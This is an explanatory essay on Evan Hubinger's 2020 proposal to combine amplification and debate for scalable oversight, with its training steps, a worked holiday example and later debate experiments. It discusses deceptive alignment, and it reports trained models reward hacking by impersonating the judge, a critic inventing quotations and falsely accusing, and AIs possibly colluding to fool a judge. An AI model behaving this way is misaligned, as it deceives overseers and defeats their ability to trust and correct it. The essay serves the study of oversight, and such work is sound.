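# Combining amplification and debate: Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal and the practice of recombining alignment ideas

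## Amplification, debate and the reasons for joining them

On 5 February 2020, Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *Synthesizing amplification and debate* on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people want. The post combines two earlier proposals, amplification and debate, into one procedure for training an AI system more capable than its supervisors. It is a short sketch with no experiments. Both earlier proposals came out of OpenAI in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both.

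Any machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go because the rules determine who won, and people can supply it for object recognition by labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a job, or take in enough of it to judge whether a machine did it well. Waiting for results is slow, because data on the long-term health of a transit system, for example, might arrive ten years late. Training on a quick substitute is risky. User-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit well enough until a system starts maximising it, but the system may then learn to manipulate users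 into giving high ratings.

### Amplification

Christiano and his co-authors let a human H consult copies of the model M that is being trained. The amplified model, Amp(M), is H answering a question with access to M.

Suppose H has to choose the better of two designs for a city's transit system. H asks M which design would be more useful, which would cost less in total, and what could go wrong with each, then weighs the answers and gives a verdict. Each question can be split further, for example by dividing total cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. M then trains to give in one step the verdict that H reached by calling M several times. As M improves, it gives H better help, so Amp(M) produces better answers for M to train on.

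At the start M answers at random and H works more or less alone, so M first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. After that, the answers it learns from change as M improves. The process continues as long as H with several copies of M does somewhat better than one copy alone, and a ten per cent advantage would be enough. The method depends on the assumption that people can split up hard real-world questions well enough to keep that advantage, which Christiano and colleagues did not test. Their experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. On these problems the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

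Imitative amplification is the version in which M's only task is to reproduce the answers of Amp(M). Its attraction is that one can describe perfect success. If M matches Amp(M) on every question, then M answers as H would with M's help, and the M that H consults does the same, and so on. Unrolling this gives an unlimited tree of humans, each able to put subquestions to the humans below. This ideal is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer H would give if H could ask HCH anything. No finite set of training questions guarantees that M will reach this ideal, so the set has to keep widening during training.

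### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents can be copies of a single network, which improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess.

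"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped there would choose it because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones, rather than listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses. The hope is that when both agents are strong, a single line is good evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

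Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a claim to be tested and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can make only quick checks and sees a single proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Human judges, however, may simply prefer what they already believe. The paper's one experiment did not involve humans. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and competition between agents over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

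### How close the two already were

Amplification and debate were already closely related when Hubinger combined them. Irving and his co-authors came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and a section of their paper treats the two as approximately equivalent. Debate corresponds to the standard description of the complexity class PSPACE in terms of games of limited length, and amplification corresponds to the standard description in terms of recursion of limited depth.

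The two methods also have corresponding parts. The model that answers questions in amplification resembles one of the debaters, and the human who assembles the subanswers resembles the judge. But in amplification, H or a model trained to copy H asks the subquestions, while in debate an opponent trained to find the weak point asks them. This gives debate an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick out the important one. For example, if the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate over the best one can finish in two moves, whereas an amplification tree has to grow deeper as the list of destinations grows.

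Irving and colleagues also describe how to make each method more like the other, by training the questioner in amplification as an adversary or by training debaters partly on statements written by humans. They end by noting that properties of one method can transfer to the other. So the idea of a hybrid was in print almost two years before Hubinger's post.

In the forum discussion of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, asked how amplification and debate would compare in practice. Irving thought it was too early to tell them apart. Christiano replied that in the long run he expected to train amplification by imitation plus reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high reward. In the default form he described, the model offers two answers, H asks the model subquestions to help pick the better one, and the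 model is rewarded for the answer H picks. This is already very nearly a debate. According to Christiano, the remaining difference is that in amplification the model answers each subquestion as if it were the main question, whereas a debater answers it to support one side.

Christiano's main argument for debate was that it could direct training toward errors that amplification might miss. An error deep in the tree of subquestions may do harm for a long time if training never happens to visit that branch. A debater rewarded for exposing the error has a reason to steer the discussion there. This is a good argument for adding debate to amplification in particular, because debate could correct a weakness in amplification, but it assumes that the debater can find the error.

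### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger approached these proposals with terms that the 2018 papers lack. His survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (May 2020) judges every proposal partly on outer and inner alignment. The forum version of the survey describes outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the training objective. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces such a model. A network can score well in training while pursuing some other goal that earns the same score. In the worst case, it behaves well only because it is in training, which Hubinger calls deceptive alignment.

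His hybrid includes two further tools to address the second problem. Transparency tools inspect what a model computes internally, beyond what it outputs. Relaxed adversarial training adds a penalty to the training objective based on an overseer's estimate of the probability that the model would behave catastrophically. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model misbehaves, so the relaxed version is useful when nobody can construct the dangerous situation during training.

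Alex Turner later argued that the division turns one hard problem into two harder ones. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's (2023) summary of his essay, he thought it unnecessary to capture what we want in a loss function and then make the AI care about nothing else. Hubinger's case for imitation, however, depends on taking the first half of the division seriously.

### Why add a reward to imitation?

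An exchange under Daniel Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) directly prompted the proposal. Kokotajlo had argued that developers using safety schemes such as debate and amplification face a dilemma. If they train a system from scratch on debates or on imitating humans, they will fall behind developers who use the most productive training environments. If they first build the most capable system they can and only then retrain it for the safety scheme, the system may already have goals of its own and a reason to hide them.

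Christiano answered that he would do neither. He imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together from the start, with each update improving both, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". A question-answerer added afterwards could not use the patterns the agent had learned from its main task. Its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's behaviour, and so of little use for defining a reward or recognising a catastrophe. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it probably would, if this were done carefully, but said it was an empirical question.

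Hubinger resisted this, suggesting in the same thread that choosing the training questions well might make a full RL objective unnecessary. He also said there was "a real safety benefit" in knowing the theoretical optimum of one's loss function. He explained why in a post on 10 January 2020, *Outer alignment and imitative amplification*, where he calls a loss function outer aligned at optimum if every model that achieves the best possible score on it is at least trying to do what we want. Although no real model achieves that score, he argued that a measure that stays valid at its extreme is much less likely to diverge from our goals as more capable models optimize it harder.

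By this test imitation does well, since its optimum is HCH, a tree of people whose parts we can reason about. Hubinger compared it with approval-based amplification, where M's reward is the approval of Amp(M). The optimum there is a tree in which humans alternate with models optimized for approval, and people often approve of things that don't deserve it. Debate with a human judge is supposed to fix this by having an opponent expose the trick. Hubinger doubted that it would, because a false claim can be more persuasive than a true one or harder to attack. His more basic objection was that we don't know what perfect debating looks like, so we can't say whether it is safe.

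The weak point here is HCH itself. Commenters pointed out that human societies are also made of humans and regularly do things no single member would choose. Hubinger replied that a carefully instructed HCH was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned, which is a significant concession. Christiano had already observed, in the 2018 discussion of debate, that amplification by pure imitation can reproduce RL step by step if H solves a problem by generating candidate solutions and keeping the best. Such a tree brings back the dangers of optimisation even though the training uses no reward. Forbidding H to search in this way removes the danger but may also remove the ability to solve the problem.

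A month later, Hubinger wanted a reward as well. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, asked him why in a comment on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* and offered two possible reasons. An auxiliary RL objective, a reward added to another training goal to help the model learn, might teach useful internal representations quickly when the task suits RL, as Atari games do. Or it might be needed because M cannot imitate perfectly, and imitation training does not necessarily credit an imperfect imitator for the right things. Shah guessed that Hubinger meant the second, and Hubinger confirmed it.

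Christiano gives the argument behind the second reason in his essay *Against mimicry*. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the rest. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does. If it always knocks them over, it matches the person's behaviour in one trial out of twenty, whereas if it stacks them slowly it never does, because the person never stacks slowly. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time. We want it to stack the blocks, even slowly, and rewarding it for a finished stack would encourage that directly.

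Amplification makes this trouble permanent, since Amp(M) is by design more capable than M. Christiano said in the 2018 thread that M would never have the capacity to copy Amp(M) exactly. If he is right, Hubinger's best argument for imitation applies only at a point that training does not reach, and we need to attend to how models behave short of that point. A reward could help there, but an approval reward would bring back the gaming that Hubinger had objected to in January. Debate offered a reward that an opponent contests, and Hubinger proposed to take it from debates between copies of Amp(M) while M kept learning to imitate Amp(M).

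## The combined training procedure, step by step

The debaters in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* are copies of Amp(M) instead of M, so one debate produces two training signals. The outcome gives a reward for RL. Each argument is also Amp(M)'s answer to a question that M can attempt alone, and the distance between the two answers gives a supervised loss.

The notation below is reconstructed from the post's verbal definitions, because some online copies have lost most of the original symbols. M′ is a target network, a recent frozen copy of M. Where M′ appears in each step is also reconstructed.

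### One debate from start to finish

Let S be the record of the debate, which is empty at the start. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a question Q from the training distribution.
2. Generate argument number t, counting from zero: a_t = Amp(M′)("What is the next argument you would give on Q in context S?").
3. Add a_t to S, with a trace of how Amp(M′) arrived at it.
4. Ask Amp(M′) whether a_t is a sufficient answer to Q, given S. If it is not, add one to t and return to step 2.
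5. Ask Amp(M′) whether the even-numbered arguments did more than the odd-numbered ones to help answer Q. The more helpful side gets a reward of +1 and the other side gets −1.
6. Train M on the debate reward, the imitation loss and a penalty for the probability of catastrophe, which Amp(M′) estimates.

The imitation loss is the sum over t of d(M(q_t), a_t), where q_t is the question from step 2 that produced a_t, and d is some measure of distance between two pieces of natural language. Hubinger doesn't specify d. The questions in steps 4 and 5 also go to Amp(M′), so one could add them to the sum and train M to stop debates and judge them as Amp(M′) does.

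The reward goes to a team of a human, H, and a model, M, but only M is trained. In Hubinger's survey, M's answers to H's questions count as actions, and each action receives the team's reward. Suppose H asks what could go wrong with a trip to Bali and M mentions passports. Training then makes that reply more or less likely, depending on which team wins. If M′, a copy of M, gave the reply, training has to treat it as M's own, which is reasonable while the copy is recent.

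Shah asked whether the arguments were the same thing as answers. Hubinger replied that each argument should include the debater's answer. This is looser than the original rules, under which both agents state their answers before the arguing starts. A debater in the hybrid could open with Alaska and switch to Hawaii on the next turn, and only the judge's disapproval would discourage it. In the pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest agent's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four, when the lying agent didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The hybrid could easily adopt the rule that debaters commit to an answer first.

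The trace in step 3 contains whatever a debater's transparency tool needs to inspect the computation behind the opponent's last argument. Irving and colleagues had similarly suggested giving each agent access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. They also wanted training to treat the shared activations as fixed, so that Alice would not learn to adjust hers to influence Bob. In the hybrid, the trace is incomplete because part of each debater is a person. It can include H's questions and the computation inside M′, but not H's reasons for finding an answer convincing.

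### The target network and the human's share of the work

Christiano and colleagues describe a model in amplification as chasing a moving target, since every improvement in M changes the answers that M is supposed to imitate. Other kinds of RL have a similar problem when one network both makes predictions and supplies the values it is training to predict. The usual remedy is to have a delayed copy of the network supply those values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a compromise, because learning may be unstable if the target changes at every step and cannot progress if the target never changes. Developers can replace the copy at fixed intervals or move it slightly toward the current network at every step. Either way the copy lags behind, a limitation that *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce. In the hybrid, the lag means that M learns from debates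 in which H consulted a slightly out-of-date copy of M.

Human time is a more serious constraint. A debate of four arguments needs nine calls to Amp(M′): four to produce the arguments, four to decide whether to stop and one for the verdict. H may ask several questions during each call. Hubinger therefore uses a random rule to select which calls are worth H's time, and the model answers the rest alone. In his survey, he suggests replacing H a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when the model is confident. Christiano and colleagues had instead trained a separate model to predict H's decisions and used it to generate the training answers.

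For an example of such a rule, Hubinger cites *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, an earlier forum post. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the cycle in which a model learns from its own amplified version. The proposal aims to improve amplification with a debate-like adversary, a second model that learns to predict how good an answer is. H splits a question into two subquestions, the main model answers both, and the adversary scores the answers. The subquestion with the worse score goes back to H, who may answer it or split it again, while the model's answer to the other one stands. Because of random noise in the scores, H sometimes gets the subquestion that looked safer. A confidence threshold determines when the model can take over H's role.

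A commenter proposed a simpler version that is closer to what the hybrid needs. For each subquestion, a biased coin flip determines whether it goes back to H, with odds that depend on the adversary's score, so neither, one or both may go back.

With a perfect adversary, the number of steps needed to find an error grows with the logarithm of the size of the question tree, so a tree of a thousand questions takes about ten steps instead of up to a thousand. But the proposal includes a warning that if the model and the adversary had goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it arbitrarily unlikely that H ever sees a particular question. Skipping H could have wider effects in the hybrid, because the same kind of call produces the arguments, ends the debate and picks the winner. If the rule skipped H every time, M′ would debate itself and then judge the result.

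### Three ways to combine the losses

Hubinger's first option is a weighted sum. It is easiest to write this for one argument at a time, because the two sides' rewards cancel out over a whole debate:

score_t = (1 − α) r_t − α d_t − λ p_t

Here r_t is the reward of the side that made the argument, d_t is the distance between M's own attempt and a_t, and p_t is the estimated probability of catastrophe. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The goal of training is to raise the score.

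Because the score is a weighted sum, M can raise it by imitating less well if that helps it win. Suppose d runs from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5. Turning a loss into a win raises the score by 1, while going from perfect imitation to none lowers it by only 0.5. On this scale, α must be above two-thirds for abandoning imitation completely to lower the score more than a win raises it.

The second option, constrained RL, rules out that trade by having M maximise the debate reward while keeping the imitation loss below some limit c. Hubinger names CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) explains, CPO restricts how far each update can move the model's behaviour and keeps an expected cost under a set limit. In the hybrid, that cost would be the imitation loss. Once M is within the limit, training no longer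 pushes it closer, so perfect training would produce the best debater within distance c of its target, and that debater need not be HCH. According to Hubinger's survey, whether this is safe depends on the distance measure and on how well HCH tolerates small deviations. A measure that counts changed words, for example, would put "go to Bali" very close to "don't go to Bali".

The third option puts the imitation loss inside the RL reward, for example by replacing r_t with r_t − βd_t, where β is another weight. M learns differently from this than from the weighted sum, though the formulas look similar. A supervised loss shows M which answer to move toward, but from a reward it gets only a number and has to find by trial which answers raise it. If the reward covers a whole debate, M also gains by making later arguments easier to copy, which makes this option look like the worst of the three.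 Hubinger's survey mentions this danger for amplification in general, where a model trained on the consequences of its answers might make them simpler and less useful so that the human consulting it becomes easier to predict.

### The holiday question, twice

Shah also asked for a concrete example, such as Bali versus Alaska, and the post has none. All the numbers in the example below are invented. A distance of 0 means M and Amp(M′) gave the same answer, and 1 means their answers had nothing in common. The weights are α = 0.5 and λ = 1, and every argument has a catastrophe probability of 0.01.

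In the first run, H asks M′ about prices and then argues for Alaska because it is cheap. M alone also outputs Alaska but with a different reason, so the distance is 0.2. Amp(M′) judges the argument sufficient, so the debate ends. There is no odd-numbered argument to compare it with, so we set the reward to zero. The score is −0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = −0.11. Apart from the 0.01 penalty, the score depends only on how closely M imitates H's argument, as in imitative amplification.

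The zero is an assumption, and it affects what M is rewarded for. If a debater with no opponent counted as the winner, the score would be 0.39, and M would be rewarded for any opening argument that Amp(M′) accepts at once. That would bring back approval-based amplification, which Hubinger had criticised a month earlier.

In the second run, Amp(M′) judges the case for Alaska insufficient. After three more arguments, it stops the debate and rules for the odd side.

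| Argument | Side | Reward | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Alaska, because it is cheap | Even | −1 | 0.2 | −0.61 |
| 1. Bali, because it is warmer | Odd | +1 | 0.1 | +0.44 |
| 2. Alaska, because the passport for Bali won't arrive in time | Even | −1 | 0.6 | −0.81 |
| 3. Bali, because an expedited passport takes two weeks | Odd | +1 | 0.3 | +0.34 |

The passport argument gets the worst score. M did not mention the passport when it answered alone, so the imitation loss trains it to raise the point next time. The debate reward trains M not to raise it, because the side that did so lost, even though the point brought out the fact that settled the question. Good points may win often enough over many debates for this to matter less, but here the two signals conflict, and their relative strength depends on α.

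### The two controls

Hubinger gives two ways to move the procedure between pure amplification and pure debate. One is to anneal the weights, which he explained in a comment as letting the influence of one loss decay to zero over time. In the formula above, moving α toward 1 leaves imitation and moving it toward 0 leaves the debate reward, while the catastrophe penalty remains in both cases. In his survey, he recommends moving toward imitation in most cases, so that the limit is HCH. The debate reward would then help M early in training and disappear later.

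The other control is the stopping rule. Hubinger says that stopping every debate after one argument gives pure imitative amplification, and that longer debates come closer and closer to pure debate. The first claim is right, provided that an unopposed argument earns no reward. The second doesn't follow, because each argument adds an imitation loss as well as a reward. In the example, the weighted imitation loss was 0.1 in the short run and 0.6 in the long one. Once a second argument has introduced the debate reward, the balance between reward and imitation depends on α, however long the debate is. Later arguments may make the verdict better informed, but they don't remove the imitation loss. Pure debate requires α to go to zero as well.

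Hubinger also likes the stopping rule because it should adapt to how well amplification works. When amplification works well, the first answer will usually be sufficient and the debate will end there; otherwise, it will go on. But it will go on only if Amp(M′) recognises that the answer it has just produced is inadequate. If H and M′ both overlook the passport, "Bali" may look sufficient, and the debate ends before anyone can object.

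Irving and colleagues excluded this kind of stopping for the same reason. In their game, the debaters decide when to end, not the judge. A judge persuaded by each new argument about the holiday would alternate between Alaska and Bali, so the stopping point would determine the destination. Irving and colleagues also proposed checking the debate by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the debate is not working. The hybrid already consults Amp(M′) after every argument, so this check would take little extra computation.

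The rule can also fail by never ending the debate. One commenter pointed out that a weak M might never produce an answer that satisfies Amp(M). A limit on the number of turns, which the original game has, would prevent this.

### A different judge

Even with α at zero and a long debate, the hybrid would differ from the original game because Amp(M′) is the judge. In the original, a human without an AI adviser judges the debate, though Irving and colleagues allowed a model trained to predict the human's verdicts to judge most debates, which saves human time. They assumed that judging is easier than debating, so this model could be weaker than the debaters.

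The change lets the judge improve as M improves, ask for an explanation of a technical point, and use transparency tools on the traces. But the same M′ advises both debaters and the judge. If M′ is wrong about how long a passport takes, one debater could base an argument on the mistake, the other could fail to challenge it, and the judge could accept it. An unaided human judge might know less about passports but would not automatically share the mistake.

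Researchers now also train debaters with a language model as the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that models trained by RL learn to fool such a judge into giving high rewards, and that adding an opponent reduces the problem. An opponent helps only if it notices the error, and in Hubinger's procedure it has the same adviser as the other participants.

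## Whether the hybrid keeps its parents' strengths

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger argued that the procedure can end at HCH, so it is about as likely to be outer aligned as imitative amplification. He also expected it to keep the training benefits of an RL reward. Debate would contribute arguments that people wouldn't have thought of, and debaters who learn to inspect each other for deception. He was less confident about inner alignment, which he called "still quite questionable" and dependent on the available transparency tools.

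Each of these claims is plausible alone, but they are harder to accept together. If training ends in pure imitation, M keeps what it learned from debate only where imitation preserves it.

### Ending at HCH

The claim about HCH is right as far as the training objective goes. Once the debate reward has decayed to zero, the best possible score is the same as if there had never been a debate. The catastrophe penalty doesn't change that optimum if M can imitate HCH in a demonstrably non-catastrophic way, an assumption Hubinger states in his survey.

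Real training never reaches the optimum that the hybrid shares with imitative amplification, so what M learned earlier still matters. Two models can give the same answers to every training question but different answers elsewhere. A model trained to win debates may have picked up habits of persuasion that the imitation loss won't correct if they don't show up on the training questions.

The survey discusses the problem under amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, and cites the debate hybrid as an example. Hubinger thought that rewarding M for a human's performance could make M more transparent, because M has to learn to present information in a form people can use. But a model rewarded for changing what a human does may also learn to trick the human.

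The reward also makes it harder to check for myopia. In the survey's sense, a myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, without regard to the consequences. Hubinger hoped that verifying myopia would be easier than searching for deception directly, and would rule deception out. Imitation suits this plan, but a debate reward doesn't, because the value of an opening argument depends on the replies to it. Alice might propose Alaska, regardless of what HCH would have recommended, because she expects Bob to answer badly. According to the survey, even a partial reward of this kind could push M strongly away from myopia.

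### A human inside each debater

Shah's main objection in the comments was that he couldn't see what would make the hybrid reach the equilibrium of debate. In a zero-sum game, self-play should converge on a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that honest play would be the equilibrium of debate. If so, one can study the equilibrium and ignore the training that led to it.

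Hubinger replied that he had left the zero-sum reward unchanged, so self-play would still find the equilibrium if training moved toward pure debate. Shah pointed out that people help produce the arguments and don't behave as though they are in a zero-sum game. In his example, a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who is biased against paper and plays rock a third of the time when the model recommends paper. Shah calculated that the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%.

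The arithmetic is correct. The person follows two-thirds of the paper recommendations, so paper comes up in a third of games. Rock also comes up in a third of games, made up of the 17% where the model recommends it and the 17% where the person overrides paper. The table adds two cases that follow from the same bias.

| Model's advice (rock, paper, scissors) | What the person plays |
|---|---|
| Even advice: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/9, 2/9, 1/3 |
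| Shah's best advice: 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Where repeated imitation ends: 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

With Shah's best advice, the person and the model together play the ordinary equilibrium, because the model compensates for the person's bias. It can do this as long as the person overrides advice to play paper no more than half the time. So a human in the loop does not by itself keep the two teams from playing the equilibrium.

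We want to use M without the person, but on its own, a model that has learned Shah's best advice plays paper half the time, and an opponent can exploit this by always playing scissors. Training M to recommend whatever the person actually played doesn't solve the problem, because paper loses a third of its share in every round of copying until M never recommends it. An opponent who always plays paper then wins two games in three.

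Shah, who noticed the conflict between winning and imitating, also suggested a defence. Amp(M) is supposed to be more capable than M, so perhaps anyone we trust to take part in amplification will improve M's advice instead of spoiling it. Hubinger said this was basically his view. He mostly wanted the process to end at amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate equilibrium moved. He also expected M to approach Amp(M) in most cases, which would restore the equilibrium if training moved toward debate.

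In the rock-paper-scissors example, however, M matches Amp(M) only once paper has disappeared. Hubinger's reply therefore needs the stronger assumption that good advice does not make H play worse. In a debate, H would have to recognise and use good arguments from M, including the unfamiliar ones that debate was supposed to contribute.

Another commenter doubted that the reward would teach the even and odd sides to oppose each other. If the judge can be convinced of the right answer, M might learn to give that answer on every turn. The objection is slightly overstated, because one side always loses and a debater gains nothing by repeating its opponent. But Amp(M′) decides which side was more helpful, so the odd side could win by agreeing with the even side and giving a better reason. That may be useful, but it gives neither side a reason to look for mistakes. Hubinger answered other comments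 in the thread but not this one, which also suggested that a weak M's debate might never end.

### What the reward could add

An RL reward can give M a richer training signal than imitation alone. In his survey, Hubinger adds that the reward can help M learn long tasks in which it is hard to tell which of many steps led to success. The imitation loss also helps, because with it M gets feedback on each answer as well as on the final result.

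If the reward later decays to zero, though, HCH sets the limit on what M can do. The reward might help M reach that limit sooner but couldn't take M past it. Even this speedup requires good debating to be close to good imitation of HCH, since otherwise M would spend later training unlearning what it learned earlier. Hubinger thought debate was a good candidate for meeting this requirement. An experiment could test this guess, for example by checking whether models that win more debates also predict Amp(M)'s answers better.

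### Experiments with an opponent

Researchers have tested debate by itself, and their results are relevant to parts of Hubinger's case. None of the experiments below trained a model both to imitate Amp(M) and to win debates between copies of Amp(M). The main review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the August 2026 Google DeepMind paper, doesn't list any that did.

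*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about a short story. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters learned first from transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating, then from debates against themselves.

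On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had learned only from transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to persuade the judge without an opponent. Those models became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches, while the models without opponents quoted less and repeated themselves more. Competition therefore seemed to bring out useful evidence.

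Rebuttal contributed much less. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. The hybrid continues past the first argument because somebody might find a flaw in it, and this experiment gives little support for that reason. It is also unclear how far the gain extends beyond reading comprehension. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes earlier DeepMind tests that found no benefit on closed-book questions with a weaker language model as judge.

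Arnesen and colleagues also combined two training signals, the debate reward and a small supervised term that encouraged the model to reproduce the better of two speeches. This looks like Hubinger's weighted sum, but the model imitated its own speeches rather than a better answer from a human with access to the model.

In the 2026 DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen, Kenton, Shah and their colleagues tested debate as a defence against reward hacking. They trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticise those solutions, as Bob. A weaker model, which did not learn during the experiment, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The team sampled eight verdicts for each debate. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison run, the judge saw Alice's solution without any criticism. Training never used the true answers,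 but the researchers had them and could see when the judge was fooled.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, the judge kept roughly its earlier reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

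| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The gain of two percentage points is modest. The stability is more important, because on most tasks that need this kind of supervision, nobody can measure accuracy and stop training at the peak.

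This is good evidence for Hubinger's choice of debate over a plain approval reward. It also bears on the worry about opposed roles. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did because the reward overrode the instructions. However, the judge in the DeepMind experiment had to decide whether Alice's answer was correct, so Bob could win only by getting it rejected. Hubinger's judge decides which side helped more. Having it decide whether the first answer is correct would oppose the hybrid's two roles as clearly as in the DeepMind experiment.

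Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words. Even then he quibbled over the wording of problems. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate, so later turns can matter when the judge is weak. A reply didn't help with the normal judge.

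Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because they keep only Alice's first response when they deploy the model. Hubinger's imitation loss covers every argument in the debate, including the critic's. If bluffing wins, M could learn to bluff from both the imitation loss and the debate reward. H might prevent this by refusing to use bluffs that M suggests, but then H would again be overriding winning advice, and the debate reward would push M to work around H.

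None of this tests whether debaters would expose each other's deception with transparency tools. Alice and Bob could not read each other's private reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that a debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that already misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. They start with models they believe are not misaligned enough to collude and hope training will keep them that way. Hubinger's procedure also needs to start with such a model, because a deceptive M would be advising both the inspector and the debater under inspection.

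### Judges and debaters of different strength

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a weak judge assess stronger models that have had no debate training. It finds that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

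The hybrid may not meet the first condition. The critic and the judge are both Amp(M′), so neither has an obvious advantage in knowledge. The critic might still have an advantage, since it can spend its whole turn looking for one flaw while the judge has to weigh everything.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied larger differences in ability. They had language models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent, and rated both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. They then estimated how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed when each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one and every step must succeed.

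For a total gap of 400 points, at which a chess player would expect to score about 9% against the stronger opponent, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. Debate's estimate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

In the same experiments, better models were better judges, but as debaters they were hardly any better at misleading a given judge. This supports Hubinger's decision to let the judge improve along with the debaters. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to debate. The DeepMind critic became much harder to judge after training, so debaters may also become better at misleading a particular judge once they are trained against it.

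### Errors that neither debater can find

Christiano argued in 2018 that debate could help training find errors deep in an amplification tree. This fails if the debaters can't find the errors either. Arnesen and colleagues caution that stronger models might confuse the judge with what Beth Barnes, in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither knows which one. People who debated physics questions could often construct them.

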